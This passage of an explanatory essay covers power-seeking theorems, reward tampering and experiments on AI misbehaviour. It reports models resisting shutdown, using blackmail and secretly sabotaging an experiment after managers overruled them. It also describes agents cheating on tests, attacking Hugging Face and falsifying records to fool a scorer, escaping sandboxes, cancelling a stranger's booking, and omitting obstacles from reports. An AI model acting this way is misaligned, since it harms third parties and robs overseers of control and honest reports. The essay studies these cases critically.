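4. The search includes some way of securing them, and the objective doesn't subtract more for using it than the planner would gain.

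A planner that meets all four will pursue the subgoal, even if nobody mentioned survival or resources in its objective.

### A planner that is due for replacement

Suppose the support desk's planner closes 20 tickets a day, and the managers intend to switch it off tonight. It could spend half of today preventing this, which would leave it time to close only 10 tickets. If its score is the number of tickets it closes over the next $H$ days, then

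$$\text{accept shutdown: } 20 \qquad\qquad \text{resist: } 10 + 20(H-1)$$

With a horizon of one day, accepting is better by 20 to 10. With two days, resisting is better by 30 to 20. Over ten days, resisting is worth trying even if it has only a 6% chance of working, provided that a failed attempt carries no further penalty. The planner's objective gives no value to the planner's own existence in any of these cases. Because the better choice depends on the horizon $H$, some designers propose shortening it.

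The objective matters as much as the horizon. Suppose the score counts tickets closed by anyone, and a newer system that closes 25 a day will take over tomorrow. Accepting the shutdown then scores higher at every horizon. Premise 3 is therefore false for some ordinary objectives, and the argument applies only to objectives for which it is true.

### Counting the objectives that favour staying on

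In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to prove how generally the same subgoals serve different objectives. They fixed an environment and counted the reward functions for which each action is best.

In a simplified version of their example, an agent begins at a single starting point and has three choices. It can switch itself off permanently, enter a left room that has one place where it can stay, or enter a right room that has two. It can't leave either room. If it cares about its average reward over an unlimited future, only the reward where it ends up matters.

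There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four possible endings. In each case, the agent heads for the ending with reward 4.

| Choice | Possible endings | Assignments for which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off | 1 | 6 |
| Left room | 1 | 6 |
| Right room | 2 | 12 |

Staying on is best for 18 of the 24 assignments. The proof works by swapping rewards. In any assignment that favours switching off, the "off" ending has the highest reward. Swapping that reward with the reward of any of the three other endings produces an assignment that favours staying on, so three times as many assignments favour staying on. In an environment with a thousand other endings, switching off would be best for one assignment in 1,001.

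The theorem by Turner and colleagues applies to any reward function. Of all the ways to rearrange its rewards among the states, at least as many favour ending up somewhere else as favour ending up in the "off" state. The result holds for agents that maximise average reward, and it depends on how far ahead the agent looks. An agent that looks only one step ahead compares "off" with the entrances to the two rooms, so each choice is best equally often, and the second place in the right room gives that room no advantage.

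Turner and colleagues define the *power* of a state as the agent's average ability to obtain reward from there, over a range of possible reward functions:

$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

$V^*_R$ is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state $s$ under reward function $R$, and $\gamma$ sets the weight given to later rewards. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent has no control over where it already is. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the "off" state has a power of 1/2, the average of one random draw. A place in the right room has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

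Seeking power in this very broad sense includes any behaviour that keeps options open, such as a robot taking care not to break a vase. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal agents with long horizons would also accumulate resources at the expense of others. They also say they don't yet understand when seeking power in this sense takes power away from anyone else.

### Decision-makers that are not optimal

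Real systems rarely find the best policy, so *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition called *retargetability*. A decision-maker's behaviour depends on settings such as a reward function. It is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if rearranging the settings that lead it to the first set makes it choose the second.

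Their example is a simplified game of Pac-Man in which the player can die at once, reach a cherry or reach an apple. There are six ways to rank these three endings, and four of them put the cherry or the apple first, so the player survives. An agent that learned the values of the endings by trial and error would show nearly the same pattern once it had tried each ending. In general, if every setting that leads to death has $n$ distinct rearrangements that lead to survival, then at least $n$ times as many settings lead to survival as to death.

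The condition fails for a system that always does the same thing, and can fail for a weak learner. In the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge, an early learning algorithm called DQN never leaves the first room, whatever the rewards are. An algorithm that explores well can learn to fetch a key in one room or a sword in another, depending on which earns more. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that training methods become more retargetable as they improve, because developers want methods that work for many tasks.

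But the result covers some decision-makers that don't pursue anything. One example ignores its settings and picks one of three endings at random. It survives two times out of three because two of the endings involve surviving. The theorem therefore predicts which outcomes are common across settings, but it doesn't show that a system represents survival as useful and plans for it, as the premises about a planner require.

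### From useful subgoals to catastrophe

The philosopher David Thorstad has criticised the use of these results in arguments that AI systems might permanently take control from humanity. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates three claims that discussions often run together:

- Certain things, such as resources, would help achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
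- They would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Even if something would help an agent achieve many of its goals, the agent may not pursue it if its other goals count against the means. An agent that does pursue money may stop at a monthly salary, so the claim that it would keep seeking more needs its own argument.

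Suppose the ticket planner's designers subtract 200 points if it resists being switched off. It then accepts shutdown at any horizon up to 11 days, but resists from 12 days onward because the extra tickets are worth more than the penalty. A fixed penalty can therefore fail with a planner whose score keeps growing. The planner wouldn't resist if its score had a low enough ceiling, or if its designers had removed resistance from the plans it may consider. Whether concern for people would restrain a powerful planner depends on how its objective trades that concern against everything else, which the theorems don't address.

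J. Dmitri Gallow reaches a related conclusion in *Instrumental Divergence*. According to the summary in Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Gallow asks what we can predict about an agent if we assume almost nothing about its desires, and finds only biases toward preserving options, preserving present goals, and leaving less of the future to chance. An agent with these biases may still choose otherwise. Gallow also points out that disempowering humans might *reduce* an agent's options by leaving it with fewer others to interact with.

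### Objectives that nobody would train

The counting argument gives every rearrangement of the rewards equal weight, but training doesn't produce them at random. Thorstad imagines someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a person who would rather rob her, but that doesn't show the first person could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder as options creates many more rearrangements that favour crime, but doesn't make the person more likely to be a criminal.

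A second thought experiment challenges the counting of states by replacing the "off" state in the small example with "Dreamland", a region of 100 connected states that the agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. Dreamland contains 100 of the 103 endings, so entering it is best for about 97% of the assignments. If the theorem predicts behaviour, designers could make an agent harmless by adding a large enough Dreamland. One could object that a sensible agent would value all the sheep-counting states equally because they are alike. Thorstad accepts this, but then the number of states wasn't what mattered, and the fact that "off" is a single state doesn't tell us much either.

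These are good objections to using the count as a probability. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate them. They note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

Training can also make the problem worse than the count suggests. Developers select systems that finish tasks, and this can favour systems that avoid being switched off, since a system must be running to finish a task. Punishing visible power-seeking may not remove it. As *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* points out, gaining power often leads to useful results that people reward, so the feedback could favour seeking power discreetly.

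Other replies defend the argument without relying on the count. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses general decision theory to defend a "kernel of truth" in instrumental convergence, and distinguishes three versions of the thesis that differ in strength. It concedes that the thesis makes no prediction in the many situations where none of the agent's options gives it more power than the others. *The Veto Variable* derives an incentive to avoid human override from assumptions about agents that persist over time, without assuming any distribution over goals. It grants that knowing an incentive's direction but not its size isn't enough to make a prediction.

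The calculation for the ticket planner is an argument of this kind. It uses only the actual score, the horizon and the available plans, so it does not depend on a claim about most objectives. For a particular planner, it is a better guide than the theorem. However, it requires knowing the objective, which is difficult when training produced it.

Thorstad also doubts that a system clever enough to disempower humanity would fail to see why it shouldn't. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused on moral grounds. The refusal shows that the model can recognise the problem when someone describes it, but not how a model acts when it has tools and a goal and meets an obstacle. Experiments can test that more directly.

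### Planners that act on the source of their reward

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argued in 2022 that an advanced planner would intervene in the source of its reward. This case is special because the planner would be seeking control of the signal meant to guide it.

Suppose the managers review the support planner's work each evening and type a reward between 0 and 1 into a database. The planner learns its goal from these rewards. Its experience fits equally well with the hypothesis that the reward measures how satisfied the managers are or that the reward is the number in the database. This is the same ambiguity as in the maze where every door was red. But a planner that keeps learning at run time can resolve it by changing the number in the database as an experiment.

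Suppose honest work earns 0.8 a day, or 80 over 100 days, and the experiment takes one day. If only satisfaction counts, the planner earns nothing that day and goes back to work, for a total of 79.2. If the number itself counts, the planner can set it to 1 every day and earn 100. The experiment is better on average if the planner gives the database hypothesis a probability above about 4%. With a horizon of two days, the probability would have to be above 67%.

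The experiment can have only one result, because the number in the database is what the planner receives. After that, its plans would score higher if the managers couldn't correct the number. The planner might need a great deal of control over people and equipment to be certain of preventing corrections, so it acquires the convergent subgoals too.

The reasoning relies on several assumptions:

1. The system still treats reward as information about its goal at run time, and plans to obtain more of it.
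2. It thinks of the database hypothesis and isn't almost certain from the start that it is false.
3. The experiment costs little, and the planner expects no severe penalty for trying it.
4. It has actions that can change the record, and can keep people from changing it back.

The first assumption is the most open to dispute. Turner and Tadepalli point out that reward adjusts a network during training but doesn't ensure that the trained network tries to maximise reward in new situations. The CoinRun agent, for instance, learned to move right. A language model with fixed weights usually receives no reward while people use it. The assumption fits a system like PlaNet better, if that system keeps updating its learned reward model during use.

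The second assumption depends on the training method's inductive bias, as in the red-door maze. The fourth depends partly on ordinary computer security, and it wouldn't hold for a planner that had no access to the database and couldn't find another route. The incentive is therefore real for one kind of system, but the argument's conclusion doesn't apply to every AI system trained with rewards.

### Harmful choices in simulated companies

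Experiments test whether language models take harmful actions to stay in operation or to protect a goal. In 2025, Lynch, Wright and colleagues placed 16 leading models from several developers in simulated companies, where the models could read sensitive information and send emails without approval. Each model had a harmless business goal. In some runs the company planned to replace the model with a newer one, and in others the company's new direction conflicted with the model's goal.

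Models from across the industry took harmful actions in some of these scenarios, including blackmail and corporate espionage. News Ghana reports that Claude Opus 4 threatened blackmail in about 84% of Anthropic's test runs in which it learned it would be replaced. In a more extreme scenario, models could prevent their replacement by cancelling an emergency alert and leaving an executive to die. According to the same report, models did this about 60% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did it 94% of the time.

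These rates come from scenarios built to leave the model few harmless options, so they don't estimate how often a model would behave this way in ordinary work. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* reported no evidence of such behaviour in real deployments at the time, though incidents outside constructed scenarios have followed. Anthropic also found that Claude misbehaved more when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that it was a test, which makes it less likely that the model was only playing along with an obvious test. But the researchers grouped the runs by what the model wrote, and whatever led it to call a scenario real might also have affected what it did.

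The original tests are no longer a good guide to current models. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) note that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the blackmail scenarios, so they searched for new failures and found some. In one scenario, managers at an AI company have overruled a research agent's objection to an experiment that would remove another model's ability to report on itself. The researchers ran this scenario 20 times with each of 12 models.

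Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of its 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once, and the other ten models never did. Many models interfered openly by stopping or changing the work and telling the team. Claude Opus 4.6 did this in 13 runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in two. With only 20 runs, a model that never interfered secretly could still have a true rate of secret interference of up to about 16%. The researchers also developed the scenario by trying it on a few models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, so they warn against using the results as a ranking.

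In the run described in detail, Gemini's written reasoning contains most of the parts of a plan. Gemini considered cancelling the job, predicted that the team would notice and restart it, and chose a hidden change instead. This is stronger evidence of planning than a harmful action alone, although a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what determined its choice. The system under threat was a different model, so this isn't a clear case of self-preservation. The scenario also gave Gemini a history of objecting, so it may have been acting in line with the character in the records.

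### Shutdown during a task

Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, ran a simpler test in 2025. It gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that the computer would shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 trials, according to News Ghana.

The dispute over these tests is about whether the models understood that they were supposed to allow the shutdown. A model told to finish a set of problems, and then told that the computer will shut down, may treat the shutdown as an obstacle to the task. If so, the result shows that the model failed to rank two instructions, and a drive to survive isn't needed to explain it.

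Palisade therefore instructed models more explicitly to allow the shutdown even with tasks unfinished, and to prioritise this over everything else. Several models still resisted. The resistance rate for xAI's Grok 4 fell from 92.6% to 72%, but rose to 97% when the researchers moved the instruction to the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions that normally carry more authority.

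The fall to 72% suggests that unclear instructions explain some of the resistance. They explain the rest poorly, because it is hard to state a priority more plainly. A simple survival goal doesn't explain the rise to 97% either, because a planner whose goal was to keep running had the same reason to resist wherever the instruction appeared.

News Ghana says researchers increasingly favour another explanation, that reinforcement learning teaches models to put finishing a task ahead of following instructions. The model would resist whatever interrupts its work. To test this, researchers could announce the shutdown after the last problem. A model that resists only to finish its task should then accept the shutdown, whereas one that pursues its own survival should still resist.

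### Weighing a goal against a harm

Most of these experiments report only how often a model did something harmful. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) investigates what determines whether a model does harm. It combines 14 goals with 18 harms to make 252 conflicts where the model must either do the harm or lose the goal. It tests only one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, so the results don't show how models differ.

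First they asked the model to compare goals with goals and harms with harms, and used the answers to score each goal's importance and each harm's severity. They then gave it the 252 conflicts as short questions with two possible answers. A formula that adds the goal's importance and subtracts the harm's severity explained 56% of the variation in the model's choices on held-out conflicts. Importance alone explained 23% and severity alone 30%. The model's choices thus depend on both the goal and the harm, roughly as they would if it were weighing one against the other.

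In a simple test, the choice also affected the model's actions. The researchers inserted one of the two answers into the conversation and told the model to act. The model made the harmful tool call about 98% of the time after the harmful answer and 3% after the refusal. It acted consistently with the earlier statement, but a system that only completes patterns would do the same.

For 94 of the conflicts, Jaipersaud and Creager kept the dilemma the same and changed how they presented it.

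| Presentation | Harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Fictional scenario, choose one of two answers | 37.5% |
| Same scenario, describe the next action freely | 47.8% |
| Same scenario, act through a tool | 73.8% |
| Simulated mailbox, conflict and harmful option stated | 45.3% |
| Simulated mailbox, harmful option left to infer | 25.4% |
| Simulated mailbox, facts also left to find | 2.8% |

The first row gives the probability the model assigned to the harmful answer, and the others count sampled responses. The facts and available outcomes are the same in the second and third rows. A planner that scored only outcomes would have no reason to act so much more harmfully just because it had to reply with a tool call. The tool-call format seems to trigger a different pattern of behaviour.

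The low rate in the last row mostly reflects a lack of ability or persistence. In 84% of those runs, the model never reached either the harmful action or a refusal. Of the other 16%, about one in six ended in the harmful action. A more capable model that found all the facts could take the harmful action much more often without any change in its preferences. It could also refuse more often, so a low rate from a weak agent is little help in predicting what a stronger one will do.

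### Telling planning from imitation and confusion

A language model might threaten an engineer because it predicted that the threat would protect its goal. It might also be continuing a familiar kind of story in which an AI system discovers a plan to switch it off. Or it might have misunderstood what its instructions allowed. The following changes to a test would help distinguish between these explanations.

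| Change | If the model is planning for its assigned goal | If it is imitating a story | If it is confused |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harmful act no longer protects the goal | Harm stops | Harm may continue | Harm may continue |
| The replacement will pursue the same goal equally well | Harm stops | Harm may continue | Harm may continue |
| The same conflict appears without the familiar plot | Harm continues | Harm falls | Harm may continue |
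| The instructions state clearly what takes priority | Harm may continue | Harm may continue | Harm stops |

Each change needs a check that the model detected it, because a planner with a poor world model might keep making a threat that no longer works and so be mistaken for an imitator.

The existing results cover only parts of this table. Palisade's explicit instruction is evidence that confusion does not fully explain Grok 4's behaviour. For imitation, Jaipersaud and Creager found that adding a fictional scenario to the bare question made Qwen more likely to refuse, the opposite of what we would expect if stories drew it into harmful behaviour. But their bare questions already described a dramatic choice, and Qwen is one older model that may not represent others. The effect of goal importance fits planning, while the effect of the reply format fits context-dependent habits better.

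Different explanations probably apply to different cases, and sometimes more than one applies to the same case. Some models write out and follow plans to get round the people in charge of them, as Gemini did. But none of the experiments establishes that a model has a lasting objective of survival or power that it brings to every task. The subgoals appear in response to a goal, a threat and a set of tools that the scenario provides, and the same model often behaves well when one of these changes.

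Imitation and planning also overlap, since a model can imitate a character who plans, and a model with working tools does the same harm either way. The distinction matters more for choosing a remedy. Lynch and colleagues try to judge whether a model understood the conflict from what it appeared to believe, which alternatives it had, what it wrote in its reasoning and how it responded to small changes in the scenario. Clearer instructions can help a model that made a mistake, but they offer much less protection against one that understood the instruction and worked around it.

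## Language-model agents in use

The models in those experiments acted in fictional companies. Businesses and individuals now give similar systems access to real email accounts, code and booking websites.

A developer turns a language model into an agent by running it in a loop. A program sends the model a task and a list of tools, such as web search or a command line. The model writes its reasoning and a request to use a tool. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. The loop continues until the model writes that it has finished or reaches a limit on its total output.

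### The planner in the loop

Suppose the owner of an online shop asks an agent to repair the checkout page, and automated tests show whether the page works. Each part of a planner has a rough counterpart in this example.

| Part of a planner | Counterpart in the agent | At the online shop |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | The goal in the prompt, plus tendencies from reinforcement learning | "Repair the checkout", plus a habit of continuing until the tests pass |
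| World model | Predictions inside the network, some of them written out | "If I change the tax calculation, the second test should pass" |
| Search | Drafts, retries and agents working in parallel | Three repairs in a row, or ten agents with one repair each |
| Scoring | Test results, or a model's judgement of a draft | The number of tests passed |
| Observation | Results from tools | An error message |

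The objective matches least closely, because the shop agent has no separate reward model like PlaNet's. Its goal comes partly from the prompt and partly from whatever reinforcement learning strengthened in the network, and these can conflict. If training mostly rewarded passing tests, the agent may edit the tests and leave the checkout broken.

The loop doesn't require the model to compare plans either. At one step the model may predict the results of several repairs and choose between them, and at the next it may try the first repair that seems likely to work.

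An agent's retries can be selection or control, in Demski's terms, depending on where it makes them. An agent repairing an online shop can test ten repairs on a copy and discard nine, which is selection. Trying them on the live shop is control, because every failed repair affects customers. The agent runs the same loop in both cases, so one that learned to experiment freely on copies may do the same on live systems, where its experiments can harm people.

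Parallel agents also search differently depending on whether they can communicate. A program that collects ten independent repairs and keeps the best is doing best-of-N sampling with N = 10. If the agents can exchange messages, each can start from what the others have found, and the group can attempt things no single agent could.

### How long a task agents can complete

METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, measures a task's length by how long a human expert takes to complete it. Its paper *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the *50% time horizon* as the task length at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time. The estimates come from over a hundred software tasks. A ten-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the work, and the agent itself may run for much more or less than ten hours.

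In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different results. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent program.

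| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

How researchers score cheating can change a model's measured time horizon. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of equal length, solves four honestly, fails two and cheats on four. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure (the usual rule), 67% if the researchers discard those attempts, and 80% if cheating counts as success. The 50% horizon is shorter than these tasks under the usual rule and longer under the other two.

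The usual rule may understate the model's ability, since the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model gets a passing result by any means. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three figures robust, but it judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was not far beyond other leading models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the 11.3-hour figure is close to Claude Opus 4.6's and below Claude Mythos's.

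In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam objects that even a sound benchmark figure would mislead. He cites data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI, which show that the tasks agents complete reliably are much shorter than METR's chart suggests. The length of tasks that agents completed with 80% success in OpenAI's internal work also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of the chart predicted. A likely reason is that a benchmark needs tasks whose results a program can check, whereas real work often has vague goals.

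Naam's objection is a good reason not to treat a time horizon as the length of job an agent can take over. But time horizons count only successes, and an agent can still do a lot while failing at its task.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in worked. Agents were instructed to use only the specified flaw. They worked in sandboxes, closed environments without direct internet access, and OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards against hacking to measure the models' full ability.

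OpenAI invited Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, to investigate an incident involving language-model agents. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared server and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents gained access to parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July and downloaded four private code repositories. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

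Most of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had unsolvable tasks, and their written reasoning suggests they were still trying to get a passing score. Within hours, some had worked out how to generate the flags without breaking into anything. Those flags would have passed, because OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent had obtained them. But the agents had read the research paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. They spent days looking for ways to fool the check they expected, and attacked Hugging Face largely to find out how the scorer worked.

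The agents therefore had a wrong objective and also predicted the scorer's behaviour incorrectly. With a correct prediction, they would have had much less reason to attack Hugging Face, but they would still have cheated.

The two reports describe the agents' motive differently. OpenAI's report says that the agents looked for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that 97 expressed interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of other attempts, and 66 in shared equipment or login credentials more generally. The scorer was the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. In both cases, the aim was to pass the test without doing the task. An AI system labelled the agents' interests and motives, and the investigators had no time to check the labels carefully, so it is uncertain which motive was more common.

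Some of the agents' reasoning looks like full planning. One agent considered a risky experiment on the scorer that might have helped the others. It estimated that the experiment would help in less than 5% of cases and endanger its own task in perhaps more than 20%, and called it off. But many others joined the attack with only a general hope of finding something useful.

The agents also did not behave as if each were simply maximising its own score. Several accepted experiments that were likely to end their runs, so that others could learn from the result. Many of them had little to lose, because they had little budget left or expected the scorer to reject them anyway. But agents also shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and they often mentioned helping "peers" in their reasoning. They sought resources, as expected from the argument about instrumental subgoals, but showed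 little sign of valuing their continued operation for its own sake.

In the transcripts, agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and one continued with the words "However task impossible, peers doing it." One agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access because it considered this social engineering. Such objections rarely changed what the agents did. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. The transcripts contradict the suggestion in early coverage by Fortune (2026) that the agents might not have considered their behaviour cheating. The article also quoted a Hugging Face employee who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

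Wijk and colleagues had six days on OpenAI's premises and over a thousand very long transcripts, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to do much of the reading. Sol made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and the investigators couldn't rule out deliberate deception. They also couldn't run the research model themselves. Many of the leading agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators don't know, so nobody can tell how far the attack would have gone. The investigation didn't cover how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

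### Other tests and a gym class

Similar behaviour has appeared at other organisations. Anadolu, the Turkish news agency, reports that Anthropic reviewed its tests after the incident and found three occasions when Claude models had escaped a test environment. A Meta model breached another company's systems during a security evaluation.

On 4 August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported unsanctioned behaviour by Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's Sol in its cybersecurity tests. In the most serious case, Mythos used fake accounts that imitated real people to gain access to a service, attempted cyberattacks from it and then tried to hide its tracks. The institute said it had not previously seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. The deception counts against an innocent misunderstanding,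 because a system that hides its tracks has usually represented, in some form, that someone would object.

In the other contrasting case, according to Mint, an Australian tech worker asked his agent, built with software called OpenClaw, whether it could move him up the waiting list for a popular gym class. The agent found a flaw in the booking system and cancelled another person's booking. Anadolu says it reportedly also booked further ahead than the gym allowed.

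In this case, a single agent was working on a feasible task outside any benchmark. If the objective is to move the user up the list, removing someone above them achieves it as well as waiting does. The user presumably also wanted the agent to respect the gym's rules and the other customers, but did not include this in the request. As with plan C at the support desk, the prediction was correct but the objective was incomplete.

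Incidents outside cybersecurity tests have also involved agents with harmless assignments. TechRadar's *AI can be dangerous without being evil*, an analysis from October 2026, describes an experimental OpenAI agent that met an obstacle in its work during internal training and then exploited a flaw in an Australian government health-statistics service. OpenAI has acknowledged 53 cases in which agents uploaded user-provided images to outside hosting sites as unlisted links. None of these reports gives a rate for everyday use, because they don't include the number of similar jobs that agents finished without trouble.

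### Comparing the explanations

A faulty test set-up explains much of what started the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The sandbox also contained a shared server that agents could misuse. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that models were breaking out of test environments. In late June, for instance, staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it.

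But an agent given an impossible task can report that it has failed instead of attacking a third party. To explain why so few reported failure, we need to look at what training rewarded.

OpenAI's review of past training found that models had received rewards for working around broken tasks. In one case, an agent had to give a social-media post a particular update time, but the website had no way to set it. The agent took control of the computer it was running on, used that control to change the time and earned a positive reward. In another, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but earned its reward by getting access to the original and copying it. Out-of-bounds probing of this kind became more common over one of the training runs that led to the research model. Unauthorised messages between agents became more serious but not much more common.

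This is evidence for trained persistence, though it comes from OpenAI's own review. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to establish whether specific training runs reinforced such behaviour, which would require deep access to a developer's systems. OpenAI also found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to join the message board. This is weaker evidence of a growing tendency to break rules, because longer runs offer more opportunities to do so. An agent with a constant 1% chance per hour of finding a forbidden route has a 63% chance of finding one within 100 hours.

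Pursuit of the test score explains what the agents worked on better than persistence does. The agents studied the scorer, whereas a merely persistent agent might have kept looking for flaws in its assigned program. About 7% of the transcripts contain falsified records of actions, which agents produced while testing ways to make cheating look legitimate. They aimed this deception almost entirely at the automatic scorer and seldom wrote about deceiving people. The two explanations are compatible, because an agent that training rewarded for passing by any means would persist longest on tasks it could not pass legitimately.

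Unclear limits explain little of this incident, because the instructions specified the permitted method and the agents discussed that restriction at length. However, OpenAI trains its models to collaborate through an official tool, so the agents may have treated other agents' messages on the board as instructions. In the gym case, unstated limits are probably the main explanation.

OpenAI reports that, in tests after the incident, the tendency to compromise outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran the same test with the instructions and surrounding software of its commercial products. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model pursues one fixed objective everywhere. In another test, described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time without production safeguards, while the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. But OpenAI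 designed this test after the incident, so a model could improve on it without becoming more reliable elsewhere.

Zvi Mowshowitz writes in his November 2026 review, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, that GPT-6.2 Astra often extends a task beyond what the user wanted and is good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. This is one reviewer's judgement, not a measurement, but it supports some caution because it describes the same mismatch between score and intention in ordinary work.

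### How alarming the incidents are

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, accepts that these agents pursued their objectives in ways their operators did not intend, but he told Anadolu that not every incident is a case of "rogue AI". He thinks the scenario in which AI rapidly becomes too intelligent for people to control has not happened. He also suspects companies of exaggerating, because dramatic stories about their systems attract investment and may lead to regulation that favours large developers.

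The security expert Bruce Schneier finds the publicity explanation harder to believe as incidents accumulate at different organisations. He compares the agents to a genie that grants a wish in a way the wisher didn't want, and says that they "are not trying to be malicious". He largely agrees with Thickstun about the mechanism, and they disagree mainly about how much it matters.

Schneier has the better argument about whether the events were real, because Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI had connected it with its own agents, and a government institute reported similar behaviour. Thickstun's warning is still useful for interpreting the events, because companies control most of the evidence. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report by Wijk and colleagues, although they write that the report notes any removal important to their conclusions. The incidents are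 strong evidence that capable agents will sometimes cross clear boundaries to finish a task. They are much weaker evidence about a permanent loss of control, because the agents caused harm while people could still shut them down.

### Who sets the objective

At least three parties contribute to what an agent tries to do. The developer trains the model, the operator builds a product with it and writes standing instructions, and the user makes requests. In customer support, the developer may have rewarded the model for finishing tasks, the operator may ask for quick replies, and a customer may want a refund that takes an hour to investigate. No one has written down the combined objective, and each party may assume that another has dealt with the conflict.

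Other text can influence the agent too. A web page may contain hidden instructions, an attack known as prompt injection. On the message board, agents took assignments from other agents, and some asked the board for permission as if the board could grant it. An agent therefore needs to treat such text as information that may be useful but can't authorise anything the people in charge haven't allowed.

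Unstated limits are harder, because nobody can list everything an agent should not do. One useful starting point is that asking for a result does not permit every means of achieving it. As TechRadar puts it, organising someone's finances doesn't include moving their money. The user's own authority also limits what the agent may do. The man at the gym had no right to cancel a stranger's booking, so he could not have given his agent that right, even with an explicit instruction.

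When a limit is unclear, the agent can ask the user, but an agent that asks about everything is of little use. Suppose it misjudges one action in 200, and answering a question takes the user two minutes. If a mistake takes ten minutes to repair, acting without asking loses an average of three seconds per action, so the agent shouldn't ask. If a mistake can't be undone and does damage equivalent to 100 hours of work, the average loss is 30 minutes per action, and the agent should ask.

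This calculation favours requiring approval before an agent makes a payment, deletes something without a backup, messages other people, publishes private material or changes someone else's account. Some of these actions look reversible but aren't. An agent can delete an image it uploaded, but not the copies that others have made. A cancelled booking is easy to restore only until someone else takes the place.

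The user's approval also mainly protects the user. Someone who badly wants a place in a class might approve the cancellation, so harm to third parties needs limits that the user can't waive. The agent must also describe the action honestly when it asks for approval. According to OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-6.2, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. A user who doesn't know about an obstacle can't judge whether the agent's way around it is acceptable.

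### How far written reasoning reveals the plan

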